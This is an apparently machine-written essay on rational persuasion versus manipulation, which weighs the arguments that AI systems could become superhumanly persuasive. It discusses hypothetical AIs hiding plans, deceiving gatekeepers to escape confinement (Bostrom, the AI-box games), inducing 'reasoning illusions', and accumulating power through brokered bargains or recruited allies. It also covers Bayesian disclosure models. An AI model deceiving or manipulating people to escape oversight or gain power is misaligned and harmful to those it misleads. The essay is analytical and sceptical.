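# Two Limits on Persuasion: Evidence-Based Argument and the Exploitation of Mental Flaws

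## The two kinds of influence and what a ceiling means

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes, wants or does by communicating with them. A persuader can offer reasons and evidence, which the listener can check, or work on the listener's biases, emotions, tiredness and false beliefs. Advertisers, political campaigners and police interrogators have long used both methods. Interest in how far each can go has grown recently because researchers have measured sizeable changes of mind after conversations with AI systems, and some writers expect these systems to persuade better than any human can. Persuasion may have an upper limit with one method but not the other.

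Suppose a doctor wants a patient with high blood pressure to start a new drug. He shows her a trial in which 40 of every 1,000 people who took the drug for five years had a stroke, compared with 60 of every 1,000 who took a placebo. He also lists the common side effects. She asks whether the trial included people her age, takes a leaflet home, and agrees the following week.

Suppose the same patient comes to the clinic after two nights without sleep. The doctor tells her that a stroke could come any day and that he can prescribe the drug only if she decides before she leaves. He has made up both claims. She is too tired to question him, and she agrees.

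The drug is the same in both stories and may do her the same good, but her agreement depended on different things. In the clinic with the trial results, she could have found a flaw in the evidence and refused. The doctor who used the false deadline could have got her to agree to a useless drug.

Showing her the trial is rational persuasion, which works by giving a listener reasons and evidence that they can examine and reject. Inventing the deadline is manipulation, which works by bypassing or impairing the listener's reasoning through bias, emotion, fatigue or deception. Deception, a form of manipulation, means causing a false belief on purpose. Misleading someone with statements that are each true is called paltering. For example, a doctor might say that none of his patients on this drug has had a stroke, but leave out that he has only three such patients, all of whom started last month.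 Coercion changes what someone does, by threat or by removing their options, without changing their judgement. If the doctor threatened to stop treating her unless she took the drug, she might take it and still think it useless.

Writers use these words differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, keeps "persuasion" for reasons that people can inspect and reject. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by AI language models, use it for both rational persuasion and manipulation, as do Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from Google DeepMind. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "persuasive" alone which method an AI system used. Jones and Bergen also count some unintended falsehoods as deception,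 partly because experiments often cannot show whether an AI system misled people strategically, and partly because accidental falsehoods can do harm too.

### Three accounts of manipulation

One philosophical proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, in which a message flashes past too quickly to notice and the viewer buys a drink without having thought about it. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that real subliminal advertising probably does not work that way, and neither do most everyday tactics. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has thought about the matter, and so has the exhausted patient, though badly. If bypassing reason means leaving out deliberation altogether, neither case counts as manipulation under this proposal.

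A looser reading would be too broad, because it would count every influence that is not a reason as manipulation. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the body is a hard case. A smoker who already knows the risks learns nothing new from it, yet it is not obviously manipulative. If we widen "reason" to include appeals to emotion, we have to say which of those appeals are fair, and that is close to the question the account was supposed to answer.

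The philosopher Robert Noggle made a second proposal in his 1996 paper *Manipulative Actions*. Beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief ought to be true, an emotion ought to suit the situation, and attention ought to go to whatever matters most for the choice. On this account, manipulating someone means trying to make their mental states fall short of those standards. The false deadline fits this account well, since it gives the patient a false belief and a fear out of proportion to her risk. The smoking picture is not manipulative on this account, since fear of lung cancer suits a smoker's situation.

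Pressure is hard for this account to explain. The medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who remains unconvinced that she should take a drug but agrees because her doctor has made clear that he will be upset if she refuses. They called this manipulation, but she is not wrong about anything, since he will be upset. In a 2025 book, Noggle answers that pressure of this kind works when people act against their own better judgement, which is itself a mistake. That may cover some cases, but it is less convincing for a parent who buys an ice cream to end an hour of nagging, which could be a sensible decision.

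Supporters of the faulty-state account also disagree about whether manipulation means inducing a state that is in fact faulty or one that the persuader regards as faulty. A doctor who sincerely believes the results of a fraudulent trial and passes them on to a patient has perhaps manipulated the patient under the first definition, but not under the second.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits the effects of wording well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A patient swayed in this way will probably not notice that the wording affected their choice.

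Plenty of manipulation happens in the open, which is a problem for the hidden-influence account. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, gives the examples of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which often work even though the target knows what is going on. A defender of the account can reply that someone who sees the pressure and cannot resist it has been coerced, while someone who could resist but gives in has acted on a bad reason. That distinction may be sound as ethics, but it is a poor way to sort cases when studying the limits of persuasion, because wearing a person down exploits the same weakness whether or not the person notices.

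Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) places manipulation alongside the related ideas of rational persuasion, deception and coercion. He argues that no set of conditions will pick out every case of manipulation and that no clear boundary separates it from other influence. The definition given earlier (influence that gets round *or* degrades reasoning) is therefore deliberately broad. It covers both hidden and open manipulation, but is somewhat vague about borderline cases.

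### Where the line blurs

Appeals to fear are the most familiar edge case. In the 1964 American presidential election, Lyndon Johnson's campaign ran a television advertisement in which a small girl counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voiceover hints that his opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle observes that writers often treat the advertisement as a textbook case of political manipulation, although it is hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. Whether the appeal was fair seems to depend on how likely Goldwater was to start a war, which nobody can judge from the advertisement alone. If the danger was real, fear was the right response, and viewers who felt it had understood something true about their choice. Otherwise, the facts did not support their fear.

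True statements raise a similar problem. A surgeon can truthfully say either "90% survive" or "10% die". Some defenders of "nudges" (changes in how a choice is presented, meant to steer people without forcing them) argue that since a surgeon has to put one figure first, choosing the order on purpose cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a good reply: passengers on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door just as it closes. Still, no surgeon can give every fact equal weight, and the choice of facts will always sway a listener somewhat. Jones and Bergen conclude that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion when someone uses facts selectively to support a case.

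An experimenter who finds that a conversation shifted people's opinions has measured the total shift. Working out how much of it came from good evidence, and how much from slanted selection of evidence or misplaced emotion, takes further work, and sometimes the answer depends on whether the claims were true.

### What a ceiling is a ceiling on

A ceiling is the most that one kind of influence can move a particular listener on a particular outcome through a particular channel. It also depends on whether anyone is arguing the other way. A claim about limits that doesn't specify these conditions is hard to test or even to disagree with.

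The same average shift can hide large differences between listeners. A message that moves a hundred people by 10 points each on a 100-point scale has an average effect of 10 points, and so does one that moves twenty of them by 50 points and leaves the other eighty where they were. A fraudster can make a living from the twenty, while a candidate for national office also needs to know about the eighty. Susceptibility also varies within one person, as it did for the patient when two nights without sleep changed what would work on her.

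The outcome also matters. The patient can tell the doctor she agrees, collect the drug from the pharmacy, and still be taking it a year later. An influence that easily gets her to agree may never get her to take the drug for a year. To capture part of this difference, Akbulut and colleagues recorded participants' beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, then asked for a commitment in principle, and then for a commitment of money.

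The channel is what the persuader can change. Noggle distinguishes changing a person's state of mind from changing their situation, and illustrates the difference with a story from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith then climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police talk him down, take him for a suicide risk, and bring him back to the clinic, which now admits him. Smith changed what the police believed, but he didn't change the admitting officer's opinions, only the situation, so that admission was the only workable choice. In his 1996 paper, Noggle hesitated to call changing someone's situation manipulation and preferred "maneuvering".

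The ceiling on influence depends heavily on whether someone can only send text or also controls the other person's surroundings. Someone who can only send text has to work through what the reader thinks. Someone who controls another person's surroundings can also decide whom they talk to, how much they sleep and what options they have left, and manipulation then starts to become coercion. We can learn little about this second situation from evidence about a ten-minute text chat.

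The last of the four is opposition. The patient's sister, for example, might be a pharmacist. Jones and Bergen suggest that if both sides of a dispute use AI systems to write their messages, the effects might cancel out. Simon adds that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Experiments mostly avoid that difficulty because researchers pay people to take part.

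People who seem to disagree about the limits of persuasion may therefore both be right. One may think that no text chat will move the average voter very far on a question that rival campaigns are contesting, while another thinks that a patient manipulator who controls an isolated person's daily life could lead that person to believe almost anything. Evidence for one claim is not evidence against the other.

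### How to read the numbers

Much of the evidence comes from experiments that use the same few terms. The simplest measure is the percentage point (pp), the difference between two scores on a 0 to 100 scale or between two percentages. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had more than 42,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI language models. According to Simon, the conversations moved attitudes by about 10 points on average. He compares this to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it.

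Percentage points are easy to confuse with percentages. Simon also reports that the conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, which is a ratio between two effects. If a conversation moves people by 10 points and is 41% more effective than a message, the message moves them by about 7 points and the conversation adds about 3.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to a standardised effect, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly how far a typical person's score is from the average). If the standard deviation is 25 points, a shift of 10 points gives a d of 0.4. If people mostly agreed to begin with and the standard deviation is only 10 points, the same shift gives a d of 1. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that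 a random person from the group that got the message will outscore a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.8 the figure is about 71%, so the two groups still overlap a lot.

The other group is the control group: people who go through the same procedure without the influence under test. Experimenters assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups start out alike on average. A control group is necessary because people's answers vary when someone asks them the same question twice. What the control group does instead also affects the result. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the control group read information cards that themselves leaned towards one side. The comparison therefore shows what a conversation with the AI adds to one-sided reading, not how it compares with reading nothing.

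In a preregistered study, the researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before they collect any data. Without that commitment, they can try many outcomes and subgroups and publish only the ones that worked. At the usual threshold for significance, a test of an effect that does not exist has a 5% chance of a false positive, so twenty independent tests of such effects have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

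If a well-run study finds a shift of 10 points, the ceiling for those listeners, that outcome and that channel is at least 10 points. The study cannot rule out a higher ceiling, because a more skilled persuader might have done better. Arguing for an upper limit requires either a theoretical reason why influence must stop somewhere or a series of results that level off as persuaders improve.

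## What the arguments for superhuman persuasion rely on

Superhuman persuasion means persuasion clearly better than that of the best human persuaders. Much of the case for expecting it predates AI systems that could hold a good conversation, so it consists of arguments, analogies and a few informal games. Some of the people who make these arguments expect an AI to exploit flaws in human minds, while others expect it to offer people things they want, which would work even on someone who reasoned perfectly.

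### Social manipulation as a superpower

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six "superpowers" that might matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. One is social manipulation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, the AI would use it to escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wanted. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that could outsell any individual salesman might still not qualify.

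Bostrom's "social manipulation" superpower could include honest persuasion, despite its name. He argues from general ability that an AI very good at AI research could use that skill to give itself social skills. Explaining things well is one such skill. But his takeover scenario includes a stage in which the AI deceives people by hiding its plan and pretending to be nice. According to Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us*, he also warned in 2015 that such an AI might trick its human gatekeepers into letting it out of confinement.

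The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that much greater intelligence brings much greater power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a supercomputer and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but no great power over mice. If Davis is right, an AI could be much more intelligent than us and only a little more persuasive.

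### The AI-box experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, thought that a sufficiently intelligent AI would talk its way out of a sealed computer even if its only link to the world were a text channel to one person. Some people replied that they could simply say no. In 2002 he offered to play the AI himself against people who held this view, and to pay them a small sum if he failed to persuade them to release him after at least two hours of private online chat. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July. The Spectator reports that at least two of his opponents let him out.

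After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down suggested rules, and he says he had followed the ones for the AI player in both games. The AI player cannot offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to choose to let the AI out, so tricking them into typing that it is released does not count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or for none. The AI player can lie, and decides the result of any test within the game. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and both players treat it as real.

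These rules allow only talk, not payment or coercion, which makes the games more relevant to the limits of persuasion than most anecdotes. But the rules allow both rational persuasion and manipulation, and outsiders don't know which one worked because neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason for this secrecy is that people who read a transcript would tell themselves they would have held out.

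He kept his method secret, so readers can only guess at it. He may have asked the gatekeepers to think about the real world, where news of a surprising defeat might make people take the danger of AI more seriously. A gatekeeper could accept that reason without any lapse in judgement. A real AI couldn't use this argument, though, because it works only if the box is imaginary. Or he may have found something that made each gatekeeper feel guilty or afraid, which would be more relevant to the ceiling for manipulation.

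The results also seem to depend on who is playing and what is at stake. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. The gatekeeper who lost said he had started out indifferent to the money and curious about the methods, and he doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. Other people's games have gone both ways, as the titles *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* and *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* suggest. In a discussion of the second, a reader pointed out that a real gatekeeper could sleep on an argument and ask other people about it. Under Yudkowsky's rules, however, if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed, and the gatekeeper may not talk to friends.

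Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. They count against the claim that two hours of text could never change the mind of someone who has firmly decided to say no. A human persuader changed the minds of at least two such people when the stakes were small.

### Flaws nobody has found yet

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues more directly that the human mind has exploitable weaknesses. Researchers who study human vision can now construct optical illusions that nobody could have designed fifty years ago, because they understand some of how the visual cortex processes colour and motion. Nobody understands memory or reasoning nearly as well. An AI that did might be able to create "memory illusions" that make someone reliably remember an instruction their boss never gave, or "reasoning illusions" that reliably cause a particular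 mistake.

This is the purest form of the manipulation argument, because the listener's reasoning would fail and good reasons would play no part. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know whether such illusions are possible, and write "Maybe, maybe not." The comparison with vision also has a weakness, because people who see an optical illusion can measure the lines with a ruler and believe the measurement. Someone with a false memory of an instruction could often phone the boss to check. An illusion would have to survive that kind of check, or work before anyone made it, to give an AI much control.

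More importantly, their wider argument does not depend on these illusions. They say the simplest way for an AI without hands to get things done would be to pay people. Their example is Truth Terminal, a language model that someone connected to a social media account. It posted requests for money to rent its own server, and the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. When they wrote, its cryptocurrency was worth about $51 million on paper, though most of that value would have disappeared in a sale. An AI with even a small part of that sum could hire people for ordinary work without deceiving them about the work itself.

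### Time and trust

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, starts with doubts about how well manipulation works. Our ancestors probably benefited from being able to manipulate others and resist manipulation, so there shouldn't be many easy tricks left for a stranger to use. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has made a similar case against human gullibility. The historical evidence for powerful manipulation also seemed weak to Barnes. The CIA's MKUltra programme had little success in finding ways to control minds, and the propaganda studies she looked at found small effects, such as one or two percentage points of vote share.

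Barnes then points out that these are mostly brief contacts, and that persuaders lack time with each person. A spouse or close friend probably changes someone's views far more than an advertisement does. An AI could give everyone that much attention, and it could also practise. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI, whose developers could then train it on what those people said they believed afterwards. What people say right after a chat is an imperfect guide to what they will do later, as she notes, but it is a usable signal.

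Barnes describes three things such a system might achieve. The most demanding is to win over someone who knows that it may be lying and can fake images. It would succeed if, about half the time, people trusted it more than their other sources of information for the next few days. The effect would not have to be permanent, because people would come back before it wore off. Barnes gave this a 15% chance of being technically possible early enough to matter, which for her meant at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 30% each to two milder systems, a companion that influences its user about as much as an opinionated and charismatic partner would, and an assistant that people trust more than their friends. She called these numbers "very made-up".

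The companion persuades mainly through emotional attachment. Attachment need not be manipulative, since people reasonably listen to those who care about them, but a companion that pretends to care to sell something is deceiving its user. Barnes also guessed that much of persuading most people consists of standard tactics, such as faking empathy and membership of the listener's group.

The assistant's influence begins with evidence. It gives people correct answers about things they can check, such as local news or a train time, so they have a good reason to trust it on things they can't check. The patient with high blood pressure comes to trust a doctor in the same way. An honest assistant could persuade people of a great deal without exploiting any mental flaw. But if it became dishonest, its record of correct answers would make it easier to mislead them about things they couldn't check.

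Selective argument is harder to classify. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* quotes a prediction by the computer engineer Wei Dai that people will one day be able to enter any conclusion and any target audience, and get back the most convincing arguments for it. A listener might be able to examine every argument and find nothing wrong with it. But the system could do this for false conclusions too, so a listener who knew how it worked would learn little from how convincing its arguments were. Jones and Bergen suggest that whether the line between rational and manipulative persuasion holds up in such cases may be an empirical question. Listeners could respond by asking who is making a clever argument instead of taking it at face value, as many people perhaps already do.

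### The persuader as broker

An argument put forward in 2026 relies on honest persuasion rather than on mental flaws. According to this argument, a persuader can most easily get people to act by convincing them that they will benefit. This works best when they really will benefit, because the persuader can then show them real evidence. An AI might be far better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the listener and itself. A persuader who is free to use any method can choose to use only honest ones, so rational persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be. For a sufficiently intelligent AI, on this argument, that lower bound is probably well above human ability.

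The mechanism resembles market making in finance. A market maker buys shares from people who want to sell now, sells them later to people who want to buy, and keeps the difference in price. Two people dealing only with each other may have few useful bargains to make, but someone in the middle of a network can find many more, because what one person wants may belong to someone they have never met. Ten people form 45 possible pairs and 1,000 people form almost half a million, not counting bargains that involve three or more people.

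The main example is Lyndon Johnson's time as Democratic leader in the United States Senate in the 1950s, which Robert Caro describes in his biography *Master of the Senate*. The post had almost no formal power, and the two previous leaders had lost their Senate seats. Senators received committee seats largely by seniority, so many had seats that did not suit them. Johnson treated all 203 as tradable, and by persuading senators to swap, he could give them seats they valued more. They knew he had arranged it. He also learned who needed campaign money and who needed to be seen voting a certain way, and he brokered bargains in votes and favours. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but dealt with him anyway.

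An AI could do what Johnson did with many more people. It could remember what each of them wanted, search for bargains and make the case to each person individually. People who found it useful would tell it more about themselves, which would help it find further bargains, and it could use its share of the gains to acquire money and access. Unlike Johnson, it could often solve people's problems itself. This could be dangerous even if every bargain were honest. Each person might prefer that the AI not become so powerful, but anyone who refused a good offer would lose its benefits and do almost nothing to stop everyone else from accepting. Competition between AIs could limit how much any one of them gained, unless an AI with a small lead used its gains to find still better bargains.

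Critics have asked why lying so often seems easier than honesty. Someone who wants a frightened child to try a fairground ride, for example, can exaggerate how much fun it is. The reply is that persuaders who deal with the same people repeatedly lose credibility by lying, and that people distrust strangers because strangers can lie without consequences. Confidence tricksters get round this distrust by posing as someone the victim already trusts, such as their bank. Critics also ask why public health campaigns fail when diet and exercise really are in people's interests. The reply is that people's behaviour shows they prefer comfort today to health in thirty years, so the campaigns offer a trade that most people don't want. This explains the failures, but if whatever people choose counts as their interest, it is nearly true by definition that people are easiest to persuade of what is in their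 interest.

### Persuasion or trade?

Suppose Johnson tells a senator from a farming state that a colleague on the agriculture committee would happily swap places with him. The senator did not know this, but he can check it by asking the colleague, and he agrees to the swap. Johnson has persuaded him rationally. Now suppose Johnson adds that the swap will go through only if the senator votes for a dam. The senator votes for it, though he may think no better of the dam than before. Johnson has traded the swap for his vote. In Noggle's terms, he has changed the senator's situation rather than his state of mind.

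The argument is therefore mostly about trade, with some rational persuasion when the broker shows people what is on offer. It gives a lower bound on how often an AI could get people to *do* things, provided that the AI has something to offer or knows someone who does. It is much less informative about what an AI could get people to *believe*, or about a chat in which the AI has nothing to give. It also doesn't apply to actions that are bad for the person. The rules of the AI-box game banned real payment, so there was no honest bargain to offer the gatekeeper. Calling the lower bound superhuman assumes that an AI could become much better than people at finding bargains. That seems plausible for an AI that can talk to millions of people, but nobody has measured it. Negotiators also hide what they would settle for, and an AI could not simply look that up.

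An informal experiment in 2025 was even further from rational persuasion. A writer for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, opened a market on whether users could persuade him to settle it as "yes". He promised to try very hard to settle it as "no", and would have put his chance of holding out at about 80%. Yudkowsky had suggested the format as a test for an AI, and the writer wanted a human benchmark first. Users could try anything except violence and other crimes. Some threatened him with bad ratings, which he publicly called blackmail and refused to give in to, and one threatened to eat large amounts of meat to annoy vegans. Others pledged money to charities he cared about. One man wrote to him every day, met him in person and told him what the result would mean to his family. On the last day the pledges reached about $4,000, and he settled the market as "yes".

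One reader concluded that the most effective form of persuasion is credible blackmail or bribery. But a threat that works is coercion, and a donation in return for a decision is payment. The writer thought a test of AI persuasion would mean little if the result depended on how much money the AI had to spend. Another reader pointed out that we learn little about people who couldn't be moved by $4,000 from one who could. The daily messages and the appeal to family may also have mattered, and the writer said money worked much better combined with other methods, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

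He drew a different lesson about opposition, that the harder one side pushed him, the more effort the other side made to push him back. That may often be true where both sides have a stake and can see what the other is doing. But when a few people at a party press a guest to drink, others tend to join them.

### Reasons for doubt, and why a small advantage might be enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think skilled humans already perform some tasks about as well as anyone could. Noughts and crosses is an extreme example, since two careful players always draw. Chess leaves much more room for improvement, which is why computers could become so much better than human players. Sceptics think persuasion is closer to noughts and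 crosses, because other people are unpredictable and resist when they notice someone trying to influence them. On this view, successful salespeople mostly find the right customers and make a lot of attempts.

This prediction is compatible with the market-making argument because it concerns actions against people's interests, while the market-making argument concerns actions that serve them. They would conflict only over cases such as a bargain that is good for each person who accepts it but bad for everyone together. The point about salespeople may also support the case for superhuman persuasion. If salespeople succeed by finding the right customers and making many attempts, a machine that can hold millions of conversations at once has an obvious advantage, even if it is no better than a good salesperson in any one of them.

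*slightly super persuasion will do* similarly argues that an AI seeking power would not have to persuade most people. It could look for human allies who were already sympathetic, support many of them, and put more effort into those who made progress. One objection is that power works something like an efficient market, in which rivals notice and resist anyone who is gaining it. The essay replies that Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler took power anyway, and that Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his chance, which an AI could also wait for. These examples show that people can take power despite resistance, but they include only people who succeeded. They don't show how many equally ambitious people failed, or how far anyone could have planned the outcome. All three men also used force, so persuasion was only part of how they won.

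The essay expects an AI to recruit such allies by appealing to romantic love, religious awe or a wish to feel intellectually superior. It cites people who have damaged their lives after intense conversations with current chatbots, and concedes that they are probably more mentally ill than average. These cases are evidence that manipulation, or something like it, can change some people drastically, but they don't show that an AI could choose the change. Barnes similarly argues that brain damage can make someone sure that their family are impostors, but that inducing a *particular* belief of the persuader's choosing seems much harder.

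### Which arguments need manipulation

One way to sort these arguments is to ask which would still hold if no manipulative trick worked much better than those of a good human con artist.

| Argument | How the AI moves people | If manipulation had a low ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's social manipulation | Any method, with deception to hide its aims | Weaker, because the AI must conceal its plan |
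| AI-box games | Unknown | Impossible to say |
| Yudkowsky and Soares on reasoning illusions | Manipulation | Fails |
| Yudkowsky and Soares on hired help | Payment | Stands |
| Barnes on companions | Attachment, much of it perhaps faked | Much weaker |
| Barnes on assistants | Earned trust, which the AI may abuse | Stands for an honest assistant |
| Arguments for any conclusion | Selected evidence | Depends on how we classify selection |
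| Market making | True information and trade | Stands |
| Recruiting human allies | Mostly manipulation of susceptible people | Weaker, though the AI could still pay |

The honest assistant argument is the only one that relies on evidence alone. Market making also needs something to trade, and hired help needs only money. The arguments that need manipulation predict the most dramatic results, such as a gatekeeper releasing an AI he had firmly decided to keep locked up. An AI limited to evidence and payment would have to find people for whom helping it was worthwhile. Truth Terminal, for example, found a donor by asking.

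## How far evidence can move a listener who reasons well

An honest assistant with nothing to trade can influence people only by giving them information. Its influence depends on what evidence exists and how well people reason about it. If a listener reasons perfectly, probability theory limits how far the assistant can move them, no matter how skillfully it presents the evidence. Real listeners meet the conditions for this limit only some of the time.

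### Bayes' rule and the averaging result

Suppose the patient with high blood pressure reads about a food supplement whose manufacturer says it will help her. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it works. The manufacturer has run one small trial. Trials of this size come out positive 90% of the time when a supplement works and 30% of the time when it does not.

Of 1,000 supplements about which she would think the same, about 200 work, and 180 of those produce a positive trial. The other 800 do nothing, but 240 of them also produce a positive trial. So 180 of the 420 positive trials come from supplements that work, and after a positive result she should put the chance that the supplement works at 43%. Only 20 of the 580 supplements with a negative trial work, so after a negative result she should put it at 3.4%.

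Bayes' rule does this calculation in one step. It uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 20% becomes odds of 0.25. It also uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A positive trial has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3, and a negative trial has one of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. The rule is:

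odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A positive trial raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43%. A negative trial lowers them to about 0.036, a probability of 3.4%.

Before she sees the result, she expects a positive trial 42% of the time and a negative one 58% of the time. The average of 43% and 3.4%, weighted by those chances, is 20%, her starting belief. The same is true of any evidence, because if she expected the trial to leave her more confident on average, she would already have a reason to be more confident. A manufacturer who has to show her the result, whatever it is, therefore cannot design a trial that she should expect to raise her belief on average. A much better trial, one that gives the right answer 99% of the time, would raise her belief to 96% or lower it to 0.25%, and the average would still be 20%.

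That average uses her own probabilities for the trial's possible results. A manufacturer who knows that the supplement works can expect the small trial to leave her about 39% confident that it does, because a positive result is more likely than she realises. One who knows that it does not work can expect to leave her about 15% confident. A persuader who has to show all the evidence can therefore expect to benefit from it only when he is right about something the listener doubts.

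A persuader can also change what someone does without changing their average belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that a persuader who must report every result can still gain by choosing what to investigate. In their example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when she thinks a defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge knows how he designed it, but she still convicts 60% of the time. Her belief in a defendant's guilt is 50% after an incriminating result and zero after any other, so it still averages 30%.

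### Showing only the good results

Suppose the manufacturer has run five of these small trials, two positive and three negative, and advertises only the two positive ones. If the patient takes the advertisement at face value, she multiplies her odds by 3 twice, which gives odds of 2.25, or a probability of 69%. If she knows that he ran five trials and would have advertised any other positive ones, she also multiplies by 1/7 three times. Her odds fall below 0.007, which is a 0.65% chance that the supplement works.

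The advertisement is paltering because it misleads with true statements about two real trials. The difference between 69% and 0.65% comes entirely from what she knows about the missing trials. A useless supplement produces one or two positives in five trials on average, while one that works produces four or five about 92% of the time, so two out of five is strong evidence that this one doesn't work.

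The manufacturer might have a more innocent reason for showing only two results, such as limited space in an advertisement. The economist Paul Milgrom analysed this situation in his 1981 paper *Good News and Bad News*, where a salesman has many pieces of data about a product and a buyer can take in only a few. He found an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, in which the salesman shows his best few pieces and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she has seen.

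In the supplement example, suppose the manufacturer can show exactly two results and always picks the best two. If he shows two positives, the patient learns only that he had *at least* two. The strength of this evidence depends on how many trials he ran.

| Trials run | Chance that a useless supplement gives at least two positives | Her belief after seeing two positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 69% |
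| 5 | 47% | 35% |
| 10 | 85% | 23% |
| 20 | 99% | 20% |

With twenty trials to choose from, almost any manufacturer could fill the advertisement with good results, so a patient who knows this learns nothing from the advertisement. Running more trials made the manufacturer's best results look better, but it also made them useless as evidence.

### Why silence can be bad news

If the buyer can take in everything the seller knows, hiding evidence may not work. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but he can be vague. If he says "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because if there were seven, he would have said "at least seven" and charged more.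 If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller may therefore as well state the true number.

Milgrom reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide data but cannot misreport it, and his proof uses the averaging result. The salesman can always show the buyer everything, so whatever data he has, his report must leave her thinking at least as well of the product as the full data would. But if she understands how he chooses what to report, her belief after his report must have the same average as her belief after seeing everything. Since her belief after his report is never lower and has the same average, it can never be higher either, so he gains nothing by hiding data.

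Economists call this "unravelling", because the sellers with the best products reveal their quality, then the best of the remaining sellers do the same, until only the worst have a reason to stay silent. Unravelling requires the seller's statements to be true and easy for buyers to check and understand. Buyers must also know what the seller wants and what he knows. In Milgrom's version, the buyer can also verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", an assumption he acknowledged was extreme.

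Some of these conditions can be relaxed slightly with little effect on disclosure. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a cost of revealing information prevents full disclosure only if it outweighs the benefit for some sellers. Doubt about what the seller knows can have a larger effect. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits the economist Ronald Dye with showing in 1985 that if the seller might not have the information, buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller is hiding it or lacks it. Sellers with bad news can then pass as sellers with no news.

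### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman's example of an uncheckable claim is a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Best" is too vague to verify, and a bad doctor could say the same thing just as easily. The likelihood ratio of such a boast is close to 1, so a patient who reasons well should ignore it, even if it is true.

A careful listener also discounts evidence that the speaker could have made up. If the manufacturer could invent trials without risk, the patient should ignore his five positive results and keep her estimate at 20%. If she trusts him, they raise it to 98%, and the evidence does not limit how far he can persuade her, because he invented it. Someone who cannot prove a claim can sometimes back it with money instead. A carmaker cannot easily demonstrate that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay for repairs, and Grossman argued that rational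 buyers will suspect any seller who offers less than a full warranty.

A speaker's motives can be as hard to check as the product he recommends. Suppose a friend tells the patient about two positive trials of a supplement. She thinks it equally likely that he has seen only two trials and would have told her about both whatever they showed, or that he secretly works for the manufacturer and is reporting the only two positives out of five. She should then put the chance that the supplement works at about 34%. If he is honest, his evidence justifies 69%. If he is secretly a salesman, the five trials together justify only 0.65%, and he has raised her belief from 20% with evidence that should have lowered it.

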